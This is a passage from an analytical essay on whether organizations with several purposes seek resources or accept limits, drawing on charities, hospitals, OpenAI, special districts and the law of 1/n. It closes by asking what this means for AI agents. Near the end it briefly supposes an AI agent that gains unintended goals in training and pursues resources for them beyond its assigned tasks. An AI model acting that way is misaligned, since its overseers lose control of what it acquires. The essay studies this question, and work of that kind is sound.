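Some foundations go further and plan to close. The businessman Chuck Feeney founded the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982. The foundation supported several causes, including health, education, human rights and the care of older people. It gave away about $8 billion, made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020.

In May 2025, Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would close at the end of 2045. Under its earlier plan, it would have continued for years after his death. The foundation works on global health, poverty and American education, among other things, and it still has uses for money in all of these fields. Gates wanted it to spend the money sooner, so the new plan increases its yearly spending. He expected it to give away more than $200 billion before closing, about twice as much as in its first 25 years.

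These closures show that an organization can give up its resources and shut down with several of its purposes unfinished. They are weaker evidence about how organizations behave on their own, because wealthy founders provided much of the money and strongly influenced the decision to close. Most charities have no such founder, and their staff and beneficiaries may have strong reasons to keep them open.

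### Does a rising target limit growth?

A yearly target limits how much a charity raises that year. Its long-term effect depends on why the target changes. If the target rises only with prices, the charity stays the same size in real terms. If a food bank raises its target because more people are hungry, the food bank will grow, but it should also shrink when fewer people need food. If a charity sets each year's target 5 percent above last year's income, the target doesn't limit its growth over time.

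In the earlier example, the charity with a target of 75 could have raised at most 100 for services. If its target rises by 5 percent a year and donors become no more generous, the target passes 100 in the sixth year. To get as close to the target as it can, the charity must then spend 100 on fundraising, as a service maximizer would. The return on its last fundraising dollar will have fallen from $2 to $1, so Steinberg's test could no longer distinguish it from a service maximizer.

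Andreoni and Payne's estimates suggest that most charities had not reached that point, since another dollar of fundraising still brought in about $5. But donors may have become more generous over the same period. If generosity grows enough that spending 5 percent more on fundraising each year brings in 5 percent more donations than the year before, the charity in the example can meet its growing target forever and still stop when the last dollar brings in $2. Every year it would pass Steinberg's test for stopping early, while doubling in size about every fourteen years.

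None of these studies followed charities' targets over time, so they can't show how often this happens. MSF based its tsunami target on what the work would cost, so the large volume of donations gave it no reason to raise that target. A charity that bases its target on last year's income will raise the target after every good year, even if the need for its work has not changed.

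## Mission drift: when the search for funds changes the goals

A charity that raises its target after every good year may still want the money for the same things, but the search for money can also change what an organization does. Tremblay-Boire, in *Change Can Be Good*, imagines a foundation that encourages a successful food bank to start a career counseling service, because unemployment is what sends people to food banks. The service may do a lot of good, but it takes staff and money away from distributing food, which is a mild case of mission drift.

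### How funders gain influence over purposes

The usual explanation of drift is *resource dependence*, a theory that Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organization needs resources that others control. If one funder supplies most of an organization's money and no other funder could replace it, that funder has power over the organization. Pfeffer and Salancik saw drift as normal because, they argued, organizations will change their goals and take up activities unrelated to their missions whenever they must do so to survive.

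Resource dependence theory reverses part of instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued that an agent would usually protect its final goals from change, because a later version of itself with other goals would not pursue the present ones. In resource dependence theory, an organization changes its goals to survive. This can happen because its staff and supporters may want it to continue for reasons of their own. It is a separate question whether an AI agent's goals could shift in a similar way.

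An organization can protect itself by finding more funders, but each one wants its own applications and reports. Tremblay-Boire therefore distinguishes *programmatic drift*, in which an organization adopts programs that don't fit its mission, from *administrative drift*, in which paperwork and fundraising crowd out its programs. She expects organizations with few funders to be more prone to programmatic drift and those with many to administrative drift.

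Measurable targets can cause drift too. *More Easy to Serve Inc* (Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues, 2025) describes research on employment programs in Britain and Germany that paid providers by results. Managers quickly sorted unemployed people, concentrated on those easiest to place ("creaming"), and neglected the rest ("parking"). Some front-line employees received low base pay plus a bonus for every placement, so they had a reason to favor easy clients even if they cared just as much about the others.

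Drift can also happen gradually. In an invented example, a charity has $100 to spend on home repairs and job training. It cares equally about both and values spending as the agent in the earlier two-goal example does, so it spends $50 on each. A funder then offers to match every dollar the charity spends on training. The charity now does best by spending about $67 of its own money on training, which the match raises to $133, and $33 on repairs. Total spending grows from $100 to $167, but spending on repairs falls by a third.

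So far the charity's activities have changed but its goals have not. If the funder left, the charity would go back to spending 50 on each. But four fifths of its spending now goes to training, so it will hire trainers, promote some of them and attract volunteers who care about training. After some years its leaders may value training more than repairs and would keep favoring it even without the match. Most studies of drift measure activities, so they can't easily tell whether an organization's goals have changed too.

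### Drift without growth, and growth without drift

The charity in the example grew and drifted at the same time, but an organization can do either without the other. According to researchers quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines*, nonprofit hospitals cut some unprofitable services that disproportionately benefited poor patients after the stock market collapse of 2008. The hospitals changed what they did because they had less money. Suykens and colleagues cite a similar case from the same recession, in which nonprofits serving Asian American immigrants were pressured to focus on clients who were easier to help.

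Tremblay-Boire describes a nonprofit hospice that grew without drifting. Its staff feared that competition from a large for-profit company would damage their mission. They studied the company's methods, improved their own operations and expanded, and in doing so defined their mission more precisely. Whether an organization's budget is growing is therefore poor evidence of whether it has drifted from its purposes.

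### What nonprofit leaders report

In one of the few large studies of drift, Suykens and colleagues surveyed nonprofit executives in Belgium, Sweden and the United States in 2022 and analyzed answers from 935 organizations. They measured one form of drift, creaming, by asking executives how strongly they agreed that their organization sometimes "prioritizes easy-to-reach individuals over individuals with more complex demands". The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

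About one in five executives agreed at least slightly, while 32 percent chose the strongest form of disagreement. The table shows how the answers varied with other features of the organizations, after adjusting for country, field of work, age and several other factors.

| Feature of the organization | Change in the creaming score |
|---|---|
| One point more competition for income (scale of 3 to 12) | +0.13 |
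| Ten percentage points more of its income from sales and investments | about +0.1 |
| Government treats it more as a contractor | No clear change |
| Government controls its output more closely | No clear change |
| One point more use of management tools (scale of 0 to 38) | −0.03 |

These effects are modest. An organization facing the most competition would score about 1.2 points higher than an otherwise similar one facing the least. All the factors together explained 11 percent of the variation in creaming.

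After the findings about employment programs, it is surprising that government contracts had no apparent effect on drift. Suykens and colleagues suggest that the design of a contract may matter more than whether an organization has one. A contract that pays only for results gives a provider a strong reason to avoid difficult clients, while one that covers the provider's costs does not. Management tools, such as performance indicators, were associated with less drift, which also went against their expectations. A Swiss survey of 521 nonprofits, which Meyer (2025) reviews in *Breaking Good?*, gives this result some support. It found that strategic planning was associated with less drift and coercive outside pressure with more.

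Executives may be reluctant to admit that they neglect difficult clients, so the true share could be higher than one in five. But a sports club that mainly serves people who are easy to reach may be making a legitimate choice. Only 12 to 18 percent of the organizations contacted completed the survey, depending on the country. The survey also covered a single period, so it can't show whether competition caused creaming. Organizations that serve easy clients may instead work in fields that attract more competitors.

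### Comparing a mission with a program

Ma, Jing and Han (2018), in *Predicting Mission Alignment and Preventing Mission Drift*, avoided self-reports by comparing the text of mission statements with descriptions of programs. They used cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. In the simplest version, the numbers are word counts. "Teach rural children" and "teach rural adults" share two of their three words, so their similarity is

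2 / (√3 × √3) ≈ 0.67.

Two texts with no words in common score 0, and two with the same words in the same proportions score 1.

Ma and colleagues found that an organization's programs matched its mission more closely when it relied more on personal donations and service revenue, and less closely when it relied more on membership dues and donations from other organizations. The result for donations from organizations fits resource dependence theory, since these donors are more likely than individuals to have their own programs in mind.

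The survey found that commercial income went with more creaming. This can be true alongside the result for service revenue, because the two studies measure different things. A clinic that treats only patients who can pay may still match a mission statement about health care perfectly. An organization can also raise its similarity score by rewriting its mission statement to fit what it already does. Text similarity is therefore a better measure of the gap between an organization's mission statement and its programs than of whom it fails to serve.

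### Nonprofit hospitals near for-profit rivals

Hospitals offer firmer evidence because researchers can see which services they provide. *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007) studied American hospitals outside rural areas from 1988 to 2005. It compared the services nonprofit hospitals offered where for-profit hospitals had more than 15 percent of the local market with those they offered where for-profits had less than 10 percent, adjusting for hospital size, teaching status, competition and detailed characteristics of the local population.

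| Service | Profitability | Difference for nonprofits in markets with more for-profits |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic resonance imaging | High | 5.8 percentage points more likely to offer it |
| Open-heart surgery | High | 4.8 points more likely |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | 5.9 points less likely |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | 6.0 points less likely |

Home health care and skilled nursing, which were especially profitable from about 1993 to 1997, followed the same pattern. In those years, nonprofits were more likely to offer them in markets with more for-profits. When the services became less profitable, nonprofits in those markets withdrew from them more sharply.

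The nonprofits near for-profit rivals did not have higher operating margins, even though their behavior looks like drift toward profit. Horwitz and Nichols thought the best explanation was that many nonprofits try to provide as much care as they can afford. For-profit rivals take some of the nonprofits' most profitable patients, so the nonprofits must find other income or cut services that lose money.

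In *Why Private Firms, Governmental Agencies, and Nonprofit Organizations Behave Both Alike and Differently* (2004), Burton Weisbrod, the economist who thought charities satisfice, models a nonprofit that produces one good for its mission, at a loss, and another to pay for it. Suppose a hospital makes a profit of $10 million a year from heart surgery and loses $1,000 on each psychiatric emergency patient. It can treat 10,000 of them a year. A for-profit rival then opens nearby, and the profit from surgery falls to $6 million. The hospital buys a scanner that brings in a profit of $1 million a year, and can now treat 7,000 patients. It has added a profitable service and cut back an unprofitable one, but it still spends every spare dollar on psychiatric care.

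In Weisbrod's model, all hospitals pursue profitable services equally hard and differ in what they do with the profit. This is close to instrumental convergence, with profit as the shared means. The hospital in the example has changed its activities but not its goals, like the charity in the first years of its matching grant. Hospitals withdrew from home health care when it stopped paying well, which suggests that many of them were in a similar position.

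For-profit hospitals may also have chosen places where demand for profitable services was already high. When Horwitz and Nichols compared the same metropolitan areas over time, which removes fixed differences between places, they found only weak support for their result. Market shares had changed too little for a precise test. In *Rural Hospital Ownership*, Horwitz and Nichols (2011) found the same pattern among rural hospitals but cautioned that it was unclear whether nonprofits were making up for lost revenue or responding to the character of those markets.

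Healthcare Dive reports that the two researchers found the same pattern again in data on 2,500 urban hospitals from 2004 to 2019. In those data, nonprofits were still 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer relatively unprofitable services. Competition seems to have made nonprofits behave more like their for-profit rivals, though differences remain.

### When changing the mission is the right thing to do

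The term "mission drift" implies that the original mission was the right one. Debra Minkoff and Walter Powell questioned this in a 2006 essay on nonprofit missions, which Tremblay-Boire discusses, as do Suykens and colleagues. Minkoff and Powell pointed out that missions rarely stay the same and an organization may broaden its mission in response to a changing environment without giving up its original intent. Meyer similarly distinguishes drift from "mission shift", a legitimate adaptation to new circumstances.

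*Social Purpose Formation and Evolution in Nonprofit Organizations* (Kodeih, Schildt and colleagues, 2025) traces such a change over five years at a Finnish nonprofit, which it calls Inclusion. Two people founded Inclusion in 2016, after the European refugee crisis, to help refugees start and work for technology companies. Volunteers who worked with the participants formed their own ideas of what would help. The leaders kept emphasizing technology, and two of the three core members left after an open conflict. In 2020 the leader left too, and the organization then adopted a statement of purpose closer to what its members were already doing.

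Kodeih and colleagues concluded that leaders keep an organization's purpose from drifting and members keep it relevant and effective. They studied only one young organization, so their study can't show how often members play that role. But it shows that an organization can move away from its founders' purpose because of what its members learn, without pressure from a funder.

Organizations can also refuse a funder's demands. In 2011 Tremblay-Boire consulted 52 Canadian charities, and 15 reported that a funder had tried to impose a new activity or change an existing one. Only three had complied, and one of those later went back to its original structure. Others negotiated a compromise or turned the funder down, so pressure from a funder did not reliably produce drift. However, some charities may have been unwilling to admit that they gave in, and those that choose their funders carefully may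 face few such demands.

The two sides partly disagree about whether to judge a change against the organization's declared purpose or against the needs of the people it serves. A food bank that opens a counseling service has moved away from its declared purpose, but it may be serving hungry people better. One useful test is whether the organization would have made the same change if no money had depended on it.

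### The March of Dimes after polio

The March of Dimes changed its mission because it had largely succeeded. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It collected small donations from millions of Americans, paid for patients' care and funded Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. Polio cases in the United States fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

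In 1958 the March of Dimes, which had been founded to fight polio, announced that it would also work on birth defects and arthritis. It soon concentrated on birth defects, and later made premature birth a priority. Ending polio had been close to a satiable goal, since a disease that no longer spreads needs little further spending. The foundation could have finished caring for its existing patients and closed, as the Atlantic Philanthropies later did after spending its money, but it chose a goal that was much harder to complete.

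Resource dependence explains only part of this. No single funder demanded the change, and donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. But the foundation had staff, local chapters and many experienced volunteers, and it would have lost them all if it had closed. The sociologist David Sills, who studied the volunteers in the 1950s, found that many valued the organization for more than its work on polio, and their loyalty made it possible for the foundation to take up a new cause.

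The change was also open, and it served children whom few other charities were helping, so it is a better example of adaptation than of drift. But its effect on the pursuit of resources was much the same as drift, because the foundation met its original goal, adopted a new one and kept raising money.

### OpenAI: the reasoning in writing

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is unusual because its leaders explained publicly why its mission required more resources. This evidence is about how people ran an organization, not how its AI models behave.

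OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to spreading the benefits of advanced AI widely, to safety and to cooperation with others. It also committed to technical leadership as a means to influence AI's effects on society, because it believed advocacy alone would not be enough. It expected to need substantial resources to do so.

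Donations fell far short of that need. The founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, saying it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and in attracting talented people. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

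In December 2024 OpenAI argued that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. It proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, removed the cap on investors' returns and made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

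People disagree about whether this is mission drift. Meyer counts a nonprofit's conversion to for-profit status as one form of drift, and OpenAI's 2015 promise to be free of any need for financial return no longer describes its business. OpenAI's defenders can reply that its central aim is still to make sure advanced AI benefits everyone, and that with less money it would have had little influence over how AI developed.

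OpenAI's written reasoning is direct evidence that it sought resources as a means to its mission, as Charles Eliot's letters were for Harvard. It is weaker evidence of people's motives, because employees and investors also stood to gain, and organizations naturally emphasize their mission when they explain themselves in public. The mission also did not strictly require OpenAI to hold the resources itself. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building highly advanced AI first.

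### How drift can remove a restraint

Mission drift can weaken restraint, because a second goal can hold back the pursuit of resources only while the organization still gives that goal weight. In the earlier two-goal example, acquiring resources harmed the second goal. That harm doubled the burden of each unit and cut the budget sought from 100 to 25.

Suppose the second goal is independence from funders, and years of working with funders gradually make the staff care less about it. When they care half as much, the second goal adds only 50 percent to the burden, and the organization seeks a budget of about 44. When they no longer care, it seeks 100. The charter may still list independence as a purpose, so someone who counted the goals in the charter would expect a restraint on the budget that no longer exists.

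The weights can also move the other way, as when a funder insists on higher standards or volunteers press leaders to pay more attention to the people they serve. Some restraints also don't depend on what the organization itself cares about. The attorneys general who dealt with OpenAI also obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security. Outsiders have some power to hold OpenAI to that commitment even if its own priorities change, as with the wildlife laws that limited logging in the national forests.

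## Whether the number of goals makes a difference

Nearly all the organizations described so far had several purposes, and hardly any of the studies compared them with similar organizations that had only one. Steinberg compared charities in different fields, and Martin and Hill compared universities with their own past, but neither comparison varied the number of purposes. Such studies can show that organizations with several purposes grow, but not whether they grow because they have several purposes, despite it, or for unrelated reasons. For example, the Forest Service might have sold just as much timber at a loss if timber had been its only legal purpose.

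A better test would compare single-purpose and multi-purpose organizations that do the same work in similar places. Local government in the United States comes closest to such a test.

### One city or many districts

An American homeowner may pay property tax to a city, a school district, a fire district and a library district at the same time. The city runs many services from one budget, while a *special district* usually runs one service, with its own board and often its own tax. A house can be in a dozen special districts but only one city. Cities compete with one another for residents, while a fire district and a library district that cover the same streets tax the same houses.

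In *Piling On*, Berry (2008) asked whether residents pay more in total where more of these districts overlap. For each of 2,910 counties, he divided the number of single-purpose governments with the power to tax by the number of municipalities. He compared this ratio with the revenue per resident that all the county's local governments raised, excluding state and federal grants. He adjusted for income, age, education, ethnic mix, voting, population and land area.

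The middle half of counties had between one and four such districts per municipality. An increase from one to four was associated with $137 to $402 more revenue per resident, depending on the method, which is roughly 10 to 25 percent of the $1,486 that the median county raised.

People who want more public services might create more districts, which would reverse cause and effect. Berry therefore repeated the analysis twice, first using only the differences in overlap that state laws on forming governments could explain, and then only the differences that overlap in 1972 could explain. Both times, the effect was larger than in the corresponding simple comparison. The 1972 figures don't fully rule out this problem, though, because a county's residents may have wanted generous services both then and thirty years later.

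Berry also checked several other explanations:

- Districts may exist to pay for expensive construction. But overlap went with higher running costs and had no clear relationship with capital spending.
- Counties with more districts may offer more services. They didn't, and they spent more even on the services that almost every county provides. If only that part of the increase counts, the effect is about 5 to 15 percent of revenue.
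- Districts may be a way around state limits on city taxes. But the effect was, if anything, smaller in states with strict limits.

### Why a shared budget might hold spending down

Goodman (2019), in *How a type of local government you may have never heard of*, gives a reason why a city might spend less. Its departments compete for the same budget every year, so more money for parks means less for something else, whereas a park district's board has no other departments to compete with.

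This can raise spending even if nobody is greedy. Turnout of 2 to 5 percent is not unusual in special district elections, and the people who vote tend to be those who care most about the service. Berry cites a finding that members of teachers' unions in California were two to seven times as likely as other registered voters to vote in school district elections. People who love parks are also more likely to run for the park board. And taxpayers may notice several small taxes less than one large one.

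According to Berry, the effect should disappear if every board weighs the benefits and costs to all residents, because each would then choose the same spending as a single city government. His book *Imperfect Union* (2009) supports this indirectly. Overlapping districts caused much less of a problem in counties with strong party organizations, presumably because a party with candidates on several boards has to answer for the whole tax bill.

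Berry's comparison therefore tests the effect of sharing a budget, which is narrower than the effect of the number of goals. Counties with many districts provided about as many services as counties with few, so they had much the same purposes but differed in whether those purposes shared a budget. If Berry is right, one body that must choose among five purposes will spend less than five separate bodies with one purpose each, though it may still want far more money than any one of them.

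### The same problem inside one organization

An organization can have several purposes without anyone trading them off against each other. *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) models this problem in a legislature where each member wants projects for one district, but taxpayers in all n districts share the cost. Each member asks for too much because the member's own district pays only 1/n of the cost. If the legislature also has a custom of giving every member something, total spending is too high. Political scientists call this the *law of 1/n*. The two departments in the earlier two-goal example had the same problem, because each bore only half the cost of what it acquired.

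Suppose a town provides schools, fire protection, parks and a library. Each service has its own group of supporters, a quarter of the residents, who get all the benefit from it. Spending g on a service is worth 2g − g²/200 to its supporters, so the next unit is worth 2 − g/100. All residents share the costs equally. A council that counts the whole cost spends until the next unit is worth exactly what it costs:

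2 − g/100 = 1, which gives g = 100.

Supporters who decide for themselves count only the quarter of the cost that they pay:

2 − g/100 = 1/4, which gives g = 175.

| Who decides | Spending per service | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One council that counts all benefits and costs | 100 | 400 |
| Four districts, each counting all benefits and costs | 100 | 400 |
| Four districts, each run by its service's supporters | 175 | 700 |
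| One council that gives each group of supporters what it asks for | 175 | 700 |
| One council that divides a fixed total of 360 equally | 90 | 360 |

The town has four purposes in every row, yet total spending ranges from 360 to 700. Spending is high when the people who decide on a service can pass part of its cost to others. Neither the number of purposes nor the number of governing bodies alone determines the total.

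The higher spending leaves the supporters worse off. With 100 spent on each service, every group gets a service worth 150 and pays 100 in taxes, a gain of 50. With 175 spent on each, the service is worth about 197 and the group pays 175, so it gains only 22. But no group can do better by cutting its request alone. If the library's supporters cut their request to 100, they lose 47 in value and save only 19 in taxes.

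With n groups and n services, each group asks for 100 × (2 − 1/n), so two groups ask for 150 each and ten groups ask for 190 each. Berry estimated much milder overspending than in this example. He points out that the more a district spends, the more reason ordinary taxpayers have to vote in its elections.

### Testing the law of 1/n

Some early studies supported the law. For example, Bradbury and Crain's *Legislative organization and government spending* (2001) found that democracies with larger legislatures had higher government spending. Later results were much less consistent.

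Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending*, combined 30 studies and found no reliable overall effect of legislature size on spending. In the 16 studies that related the size of the lower chamber to spending per person, the average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.30. They found moderate support for the idea that spending rises with size in upper chambers and in legislatures with a single chamber.

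Four of the studies used a stronger design, comparing places just above and just below a legal cutoff at which a council gets more seats. These places should otherwise be very similar. One study covered Finland and Sweden, and the others covered Germany, Italy, and Indonesia. All four found that larger councils spent less.

One possible reason is that benefits spread beyond the group that asks for them. If the library's supporters in the example got only half of its benefit, they would ask for 150 instead of 175. If their share of the benefit were smaller than their share of the cost, they would ask for less than the 100 that a council weighing all costs and benefits would spend. Crowley (2019) offers another reason in *The Law of 1/n Revisited*. Agreeing on a spending package takes effort, so spending need not rise steadily with the number of members.

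A strong leader can also impose the trade-offs that individual members avoid. Berry cites a study by Reza Baqir that found that American cities with larger councils spent more, but that a strong city executive could restrain this spending.

These studies count the people making claims on the budget, not the purposes it serves. A new council seat adds a claimant without adding a purpose. An agency can also get a new legal duty that nobody inside it fights for, as may have happened with wildlife in the first years of the Forest Service's 1960 mandate.

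### Doubts about the effect of overlapping districts

Later work has also questioned how overlap affects spending. In Goodman's study of county areas across the United States from 1972 to 2012, going from 0.5 to 2.3 special districts per city raised local public employment by only about 1 percent, compared with about 10 percent for revenue. Most local services need a lot of labor, so it is unclear where the rest of the money went. According to *Beyond Borders*, studies that measure overlap by special districts per resident find that more overlap goes with higher spending, but those that use overlapping governments' share of all local governments find mixed results.

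*A Spatial Theory of Overlapping Local Governments* (Ruggieri, 2024) supports Berry's prediction but explains it differently. In Ruggieri's model, when a school district raises its tax, house prices fall, which reduces the tax base of every other government in the area. If a city extends beyond the school district, some of the people this hurts can't vote in the school district's elections. Spending is therefore too high only when boundaries differ. Berry, however, found at least as large an effect for districts whose boundaries matched those of a city or county, although he lacked boundary information for more than a third of special districts. Ruggieri later noted that the effect on neighboring tax bases can also be positive, since better services may attract residents.

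The most direct challenge comes from California, which in 2000 gave county commissions more power over the creation and merger of local governments. In *The Fiscal Consequences of Special District Consolidation*, St.Clair (2026) compared California with a weighted average of Texas, Illinois, Connecticut and New Jersey, chosen to resemble California before the law. From 2001 to 2022, California had on average 15 percent fewer special districts than this comparison predicted, apparently mainly because their number grew more slowly. But local spending per person was 3 percent higher than predicted, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

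This result is weaker evidence against Berry than it seems. Berry's largest estimate implies that 15 percent fewer districts would reduce revenue by only about 4 percent. St.Clair's method could easily miss a change that small, because actual spending in California differed from the comparison by as much as 10 percent in some years before the law. The size of the reduction in districts is also uncertain, since another version of *The Fiscal Consequences of Special District Consolidation* puts it at more than 30 percent. The law also hardly affected administrative districts, such as housing finance authorities, where St.Clair thought mergers were most likely to save money.

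Even if overlap raises spending, the extra money isn't necessarily wasted. Berry notes that cities may keep taxes too low because they want to attract businesses. Berry and Gersen (2009) add in *Fiscal Consequences of Electoral Institutions* that specialized elected offices can bring policy closer to what voters want on each issue, although voters then have more officials to monitor.

Together, these studies make it plausible that a shared budget restrains spending, but probably modestly, and only if someone has both the power and a reason to weigh the purposes against each other.

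### Comparing the four cases

The organizations in the earlier sections differ in what they pursue and in who can limit their budgets.

| Organization | Purposes | Can it fully meet them? | Who limits the budget? | Evidence of seeking | Evidence of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bureaus | One or several public services | Varies by service | Legislature | Some agency heads want large expansions | Many want none, and the FBI long resisted narcotics work |
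| Forest Service | Timber, water, grazing, recreation, wildlife | Mostly not | Congress; courts limit logging | Sold timber at a loss and kept part of the receipts | Two offices chose the smaller budget in 8 of 14 wilderness recommendations |
| Universities | Teaching, research, public service | No | Students, states, donors | Harvard raised "free money" for any purpose | Selective ones keep waiting lists when they could charge more |
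| Charities | One or several causes | Some of them | Donors, governments, founders | Capital campaigns and new causes | Many cut fundraising after a grant, and MSF stopped its tsunami appeal |

All four rows contain evidence of both seeking and stopping, so someone could easily pick examples for either side. The reasons for stopping have little to do with the number of goals. A charity with one cause can have enough money for it, a bureau with one mission can want to protect its independence, and a college that only teaches can want the best students. MSF's other work mattered only as another use for money.

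### Other reasons why organizations grow

Budgets can also grow for reasons unrelated to the number of purposes. Richer residents, for instance, tend to want more public services. In Berry's data, each additional $1,000 of income per person was associated with about $70 more local revenue per person. If the same relationship holds over time, a county whose residents become $5,000 richer would raise about $350 more from each of them. That increase is close to the largest effect Berry found for overlapping districts, and it could happen without officials wanting larger budgets.

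Rising wages have a similar effect, as with cost disease in universities. Higher pay or benefits could also explain part of the gap Goodman found between revenue and employment, though he didn't test this.

Officials' careers are a third possible explanation. O'Toole thought the Forest Service tended to promote people whose actions enlarged its budget. If so, the incentive would have worked just as well in an agency that only sold timber.

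Finally, growth can come from selection among organizations. According to *Local Government Fragmentation*, the number of local governments in the United States fell from 116,755 in 1952 to 90,075 in 2017. Nearly 50,000 school districts closed or merged, while the number of special districts rose by almost 25,000. A study of the school districts that still existed in 2017 would include many that had grown by absorbing their neighbors.

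An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Ten agencies start with budgets of 100 each. Ten years later, five have grown to 140 and five have shrunk to 60 by chance, so the average is still 100. Three of the smaller agencies then close, which cuts total spending from 1,000 to 820 but raises the average budget to 117. Judged by the seven survivors alone, agencies seem to have grown by 17 percent.

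Something similar may have happened in California. St.Clair followed local governments that appeared in the data every year from 1994 to 2022. Those in California increased their spending by about 16 percent relative to similar governments in other states, even though total local spending per person in California didn't clearly change. Existing governments probably did work that new districts would otherwise have taken on. Someone who looked only at these governments might have concluded that they were unusually eager to expand.

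### A study that could separate the explanations

A more decisive study would change only how purposes share a budget. A state could take pairs of single-purpose districts with identical boundaries, such as a park district and a library district, and merge half of the pairs, chosen by lot, giving each merged pair one board and one budget. Choosing by lot would make the merged and unmerged pairs similar in income, public demand and politics, and identical boundaries would rule out the effect in Ruggieri's model.

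Researchers would then follow every district, including any that closed, for at least a decade. They would record both what officials asked for and what they received, and measure pay and staff numbers separately. The explanations predict different results, although several could be true at once.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One budget forces officials to trade purposes off | Merged pairs ask for less in total than separate pairs |
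| Departments still pass costs to one another after merging | Merged and separate pairs ask for similar amounts |
| Demand is rising | Both groups grow with residents' income and needs |
| Wages are rising | Pay per employee rises in both groups, but staff per resident doesn't |
| Larger budgets help officials' careers | Requests grow fastest where pay or promotion depends on budget size |
| Growing organizations survive | Surviving districts grow faster than the total for all the original districts |

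Merging districts would not change the total number of purposes. To test the effect of adding one, the state could choose some fire districts, again by lot, and give them responsibility for ambulances and enough money to cover the full cost. If the second purpose restrained them, they should ask for less for fire protection than the other fire districts. If it made them seek more resources, they should ask for more than the two services cost, for example by using ambulance calls to justify a larger fire station.

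## The argument from organizations to AI agents, premise by premise

People can argue from organizations in three steps that an AI agent with several goals will seek resources, or in three parallel steps that it will show restraint.

| | Pessimistic argument | Optimistic argument |
|---|---|---|
| What organizations do | Mission-plural organizations seek resources | Mission-plural organizations accept limits on their resources |
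| Why they do it | Resources serve most of their goals | Their goals restrain one another |
| How AI agents compare | Resources would serve most of a plural-goal AI agent's goals too | A plural-goal AI agent's goals would restrain one another too |
| Conclusion | Such an agent will tend to seek resources | Such an agent will tend to accept limits |

The two conclusions are compatible, because an AI agent could ask for more computing power at every opportunity and still stop when its operator refuses. The arguments conflict only over how much the agent would seek and what it would do to get it. Their claims about what organizations do are also both true of many organizations, though not all. Their explanations of that behavior and the comparison with AI are much less well supported.

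The pessimistic argument needs evidence beyond instrumental convergence. If computing power would serve most of an agent's goals, convergence gives the agent a reason to want it, but the agent may still not pursue it. Thorstad, for example, would not rob a bank even though the money would be useful to him. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends convergence, concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its strength. Organizations might supply the missing evidence, because they show what real agents with several goals do when they have such an incentive. But they can do so only if the incentive explains their behavior.

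### Officials' careers as a rival explanation

Officials may ask for a larger budget because it would advance their careers rather than because their agency's missions need the money, and the request looks the same in both cases.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much this matters. Suppose we think it equally likely that having several goals restrains organizations and that it doesn't. If it doesn't, an organization grows with probability 0.9. If it does, careers still push budgets up, and the organization grows with probability 0.7. We then see an organization grow. The probability that several goals do not restrain becomes

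(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

We started at 0.5, so we have learned very little from the observation. The optimistic argument has a similar weakness, because a strict sponsor can stop an organization from growing, whatever its goals are. The table compares four cases, each starting from 0.5.

| What we see | Its probability if several goals don't restrain | Its probability if they do | New probability that they don't |
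|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, and careers have little influence | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Growth, and careers have a strong influence | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No growth, with strong careers and a lenient sponsor | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| No growth, with strong careers and a strict sponsor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

Looking at more organizations helps only if we know how strongly careers, the rival explanation, influence growth. If their influence is as assumed above, five independent cases of growth would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.78. But if careers make restrained organizations grow with probability 0.9 too, we couldn't distinguish the two possibilities however many growing organizations we observed.

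An AI agent has no salary or pension, so budget growth driven by officials' career interests is poor evidence about AI. Training might, however, give an agent something comparable to those interests, in the form of goals that nobody intended. The agent could then seek resources for those goals whatever its assigned tasks were. The pessimist would be right about the agent's behavior, but the number of goals would not be the cause.

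### What the economics of delegation predicts

Economists study conflicts like these as *principal-agent problems*. A principal delegates work to an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose actions the principal can't fully observe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a gold mine as an example. A worker who tries hard has a two-thirds chance of a find worth $2,000 and otherwise produces $500. If he shirks, the chance of the $2,000 find falls to one third.

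The owner can't see how hard the worker tries. If the worker's pay doesn't depend on the result, he shirks, and the mine earns an average of $1,000 before wages. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes effort worthwhile for the worker and raises the owner's average profit to about $1,433.

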